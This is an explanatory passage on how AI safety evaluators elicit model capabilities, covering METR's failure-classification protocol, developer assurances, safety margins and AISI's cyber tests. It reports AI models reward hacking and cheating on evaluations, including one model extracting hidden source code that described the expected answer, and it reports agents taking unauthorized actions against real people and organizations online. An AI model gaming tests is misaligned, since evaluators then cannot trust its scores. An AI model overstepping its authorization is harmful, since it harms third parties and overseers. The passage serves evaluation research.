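A hidden test is a better remedy than an instruction. If a new harness raises the public score from 60% to 75% but leaves the hidden score at 60%, it has elicited no additional ability at the intended task. The hidden test must be free of the shortcut, because ordinary held-out tasks would expose a gain that came from picking the luckiest of ten harnesses, but not one that came from a trick that works on every task in the benchmark.

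### What published tests leave out

Readers of published evaluations often can't tell how large the gap might be, because most papers don't report all the settings they used. Gringras and Salahshoor (*Frontier Lag*, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models and could get the full text of 4,766. Among the full texts, only 21.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on, and 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools disclosed whether the models had access to them. Only about 1% reported every setting that applied to their model.

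The audit mainly measures how far the tested models were behind the best available one. Gringras and Salahshoor call this a "publication elicitation gap", but it compares different models, so it isn't the elicitation gap L(M) − B(M, H). They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5.

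That median depends heavily on when the tests took place. Most papers didn't give a date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was 3.52.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how separate limitations might add up. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools or using a worse harness, to reach 9.9%. Six of the nine steps are estimates from other comparisons, and the harness step also switches to an older model. Multiplying the steps assumes that they don't interact, but a better harness can partly make up for a weaker prompt. A real measurement would use the same model throughout and test the settings in combination.

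## How do safety evaluators elicit capabilities, and what can they conclude?

Safety evaluators usually have days or weeks to test a model, and they have to reach a conclusion before anyone has built the best harness for it. In 2024, METR published guidelines for producing a score that represents what the model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation, without requiring evaluators to do all that work first.

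METR gives several reasons to do more than test a model as it is. Someone might steal the weights and fine-tune them, and users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools. A developer could also have adjusted the model so that it fails the test's specific tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability.

### METR's procedure

1. The evaluators fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. They put it in the best harness available, with at least written reasoning, a command line and some way to handle tasks that outgrow the context window.
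2. They run the agent on a development set, find the main causes of failure and try to remove them with more training or a better harness. They can stop once they have dealt with every trivial fault and all the other major causes, or with the top five causes if new ones keep appearing.
3. They run the agent on a separate test set, read the failed runs and sort the failures into three classes.
4. They repair the trivial failures and leave the others in the score.
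5. They check the results for red flags and write a report with a formal declaration.

The three classes differ in how easily someone could fix the failure later:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix works on almost any task | A bug in the harness cuts off the task instructions | Repair |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Count as a failure |
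| Trade-off | Easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair, or count as a failure after trying to fix it on the development set |

Evaluators can repair a failure by correcting the fault and rerunning the task, by patching the fault and continuing from that point, or by counting the run as a success. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, and its failures are 15 spurious, 25 real and 10 trade-offs. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives a score of 65%, and also counting the trade-offs gives 75%. But an agent that gets past one fault may still fail for another reason. If it passes 10 of the 15 spuriously failed tasks when they are rerun, the score is 60% rather than 65%.

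The conclusions therefore depend heavily on how evaluators classify failures. METR suggests that a bad habit is spurious if an attentive person without expert knowledge could spot and correct it, and if the model consistently errs in the same direction. Always assuming that a human will finish the job fits this description, but sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how many tokens an approach will take is a real limitation.

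METR hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way, or tested whether the classes are distinct and behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Later experiments give some reason to doubt METR's division of failures into spurious and real. METR lists giving up with plenty of tokens left as spurious, but when Fulcrum's agents did this, telling them to continue hardly helped. METR lists difficulty in using earlier information as real, but GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to have this difficulty on ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI stopped the harness from discarding the model's reasoning. METR acknowledges that a poor harness can cause a "real" failure, so the label means only that the evaluators don't know of an easy fix.

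The red-flag checks are meant to catch misleading scores. Failures on easy tasks may point to poor elicitation, and successes on very hard tasks may mean that the agent can pass them with a lucky guess. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluators may have overfitted the harness. If the total score falls after they exclude or rerun some attempts, that is evidence of gaming, because these repairs should only raise it. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, and perhaps on a password-locked one.

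In the declaration, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. For the first condition, METR asks in its accompanying protocol whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" do better on the test. Ideally, another team would later try, and it would need the sort of detail in a Harness Card to start from the same setup.

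### From running tests to questioning developers

METR has since come to rely more on what developers tell it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) introduces an "assurance checklist", which OpenAI first answered for GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. It also said that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and didn't verify them.

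The 2024 guidelines had asked the evaluators themselves to declare that they knew of no easy improvement. A developer knows much more about its model, so its assurance may be more informative. But it can share only the techniques it has already found, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

METR still did its own checks. It gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, though budgets above 5 million added little. It also found that OpenAI's Codex harness did worse than METR's own. After reading many failed runs, METR identified seven faulty tasks, some of which assumed tools the agent didn't have. Leaving these tasks out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because METR looked for faults only in tasks the agent had failed.

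Cheating affected the estimate too. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR confirmed 14 of them as reward hacking and scored them as failures. If METR had counted the hacks as successes and also removed the faulty tasks, the estimate would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the published figure. METR judged that even this higher estimate was far from dangerous.

Seven months later, the treatment of cheating mattered much more. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says OpenAI provided access to the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide for the Codex harness, and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably without the usual safety restrictions. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

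| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The standard method underestimates the model if it could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on, while counting every cheat as a success assumes that it could have solved them all. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

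METR thinks the prompts in a harness can also affect how often a model cheats. Cheating that a better prompt would stop would count as a spurious failure under the 2024 scheme, and the evaluators should change the prompt and rerun the task. But that might not work, since instructions to avoid shortcuts had little effect in *BAITBENCH*.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol didn't meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says the company's review didn't change any of METR's conclusions.

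METR (2026) tried to find an upper limit on the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't set a limit without harder tasks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this with its own tests during 10 business days of access. The 2024 protocol was meant to take a small team about a month.

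The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR has also begun to ask for other kinds of evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers also share evidence about internal incidents and about how much AI is speeding up their research. This evidence reflects the harnesses that a company's staff actually use, so it depends less on how well an outside evaluator can elicit the model's abilities.

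### Why a failed test is weaker evidence

A failure may reflect poor elicitation instead of a missing ability. How much this weakens the evidence depends on three probabilities.

Let q be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. Let e be the chance that it passes if it has the ability, and g the chance that it passes without it, through luck, leaked answers or cheating. By Bayes' rule,

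P(able, given a pass) = qe / (qe + (1 − q)g)

P(able, given a failure) = q(1 − e) / (q(1 − e) + (1 − q)(1 − g))

If the evaluators start out undecided, with q = 50%, the results are:

| Quality of the test | Chance the model is able after a pass | Chance the model is able after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation, few false passes (e = 60%, g = 2%) | 97% | 29% |
| Strong elicitation, few false passes (e = 95%, g = 2%) | 98% | 5% |
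| Weak elicitation, many false passes (e = 60%, g = 30%) | 67% | 36% |

Better elicitation makes a failure much more informative but hardly changes what a pass means. Repeating a failed test in the same harness may not help, because the same fault could cause every failure. Cheating is so damaging because it makes even a pass ambiguous, as the last row shows.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a simulated computer network with no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two models broke into the network in every completed run, so they can compromise at least this network without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The Astra models' success shows that the task was possible, but a different harness or a larger budget might still have helped Sol.

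Developers sometimes have to draw conclusions from a model's failures. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links the safeguards on a model to the risks it poses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. One reason is that Opus 5.5 didn't improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This argument is only as strong as the evidence that those weaknesses are real failures in METR's sense and that a better harness wouldn't remove them. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5, so it doesn't rely on this argument alone.

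Safety training can also hide an ability, because a refusal counts as a failure. Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, in a test of covert influence campaigns. Refusals are one of METR's standard examples of a spurious failure, because a small amount of fine-tuning can usually remove them.

On AI research, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its scientists and engineers, and that external testing was consistent with this. The external tests were fairly limited. METR (2026) used five tasks over 10 business days and says it didn't intend to verify claims about any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

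### Safety margins

Evaluators can allow for missed ability by requiring a model to score well below the level they consider dangerous. METR's 2024 protocol sets a separate threshold for each decision, such as whether to keep the weights, use the model internally, release it or train a larger version. The developer then adjusts the measured score for any improvement it expects before the next test. If H is the measured time horizon, E the expected improvement from later elicitation, S the improvement from further training and T the dangerous level, the developer can go ahead only if

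H × E × S < T

Suppose a time horizon of 40 hours is dangerous and a model scores 8 hours. If later harnesses could double the time horizon and further training could multiply it by 1.8, the adjusted score is 28.8 hours, which is acceptable. If later harnesses could triple it instead, with the same gain from training, the adjusted score is 43.2 hours, and the developer should hold the model back or add safeguards. Methods for estimating the elicitation gap can suggest a value for E, but they rely mostly on data from older models.

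The margin also has to cover measurement error. METR recommends that developers who want 95% confidence repeat the test until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, and otherwise treat the model as above it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper end of the interval was 5 hours 50 minutes, more than twice the estimate.

In that evaluation, METR projected how good OpenAI's models could become over the next six months. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projected values. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. METR set its final upper limit at 20 hours, partly because of confidential information from OpenAI.

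METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are only a rough check on this margin, because METR tested the model two months after the projection ended and on a revised set of tasks. The standard estimate of 11.3 hours is within the limit, but the other two are far above it. The margin therefore seems to have been large enough only if METR was right to count cheating as failure.

The size of the margin should depend on how the model is released. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can test the model again in a few months and withdraw it if necessary. If the company publishes the weights, it can't recall them, so the margin has to cover all the fine-tuning and harness work that other people might do later. In 2024, METR suggested that a time horizon below one hour made a catastrophe unlikely, even if the developer later trained with four times as much effective compute. Today's best models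 are far beyond one hour, so their developers can no longer use this rule.

### AISI's tests and the restriction on internet access

AISI tries to match what a capable attacker could do. In the cyber tests described in its *Incident Report* (2026), it gave agents access to the open internet and switched off the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. It also looks for other settings that hold models back, such as the limit on computation. A post on AISI's blog reports that raising it changes both how capable the models appear and how fast the best ones seem to be improving. This could happen if newer models make better use of long runs, because a low limit would then understate their ability more than that of older models.

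In July 2026, some agents in one of these tests took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations online, which AISI disclosed in August. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of each run. Internet access had been standard in these cyber tests, but evaluators now have to justify it.

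The new controls make the tests safer, but the tests may elicit less capability as a result. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed, as an attacker would. If an agent fails because it can't download a tool, the result underestimates what the model could do for a real attacker. Under METR's guidelines, a failure caused by an accidentally tight restriction is spurious, but here the evaluators can't simply remove the restriction and rerun the task.

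AISI hopes that detailed network controls will keep the tests realistic. It could put copies of common hacking tools inside the test environment. It could also search the records of earlier successful runs for steps that the new controls would block, to estimate roughly how much ability the restricted tests miss.

Internet access can also inflate scores, so a lower score under the new rules wouldn't necessarily mean that the test had missed something. Some of Liu and Han's coding agents, for example, used the internet to copy existing fixes. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. So some of the successes that disappear when an agent goes offline may never have been evidence of hacking ability.

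AISI can switch off a developer's safeguards only if the developer cooperates. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get access to test the two companies' new models. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra, with the safeguards disabled, suggest that OpenAI cooperated on at least that model. Without such access, evaluators can test only the public product, and a model might fail a task just because the filters blocked it.
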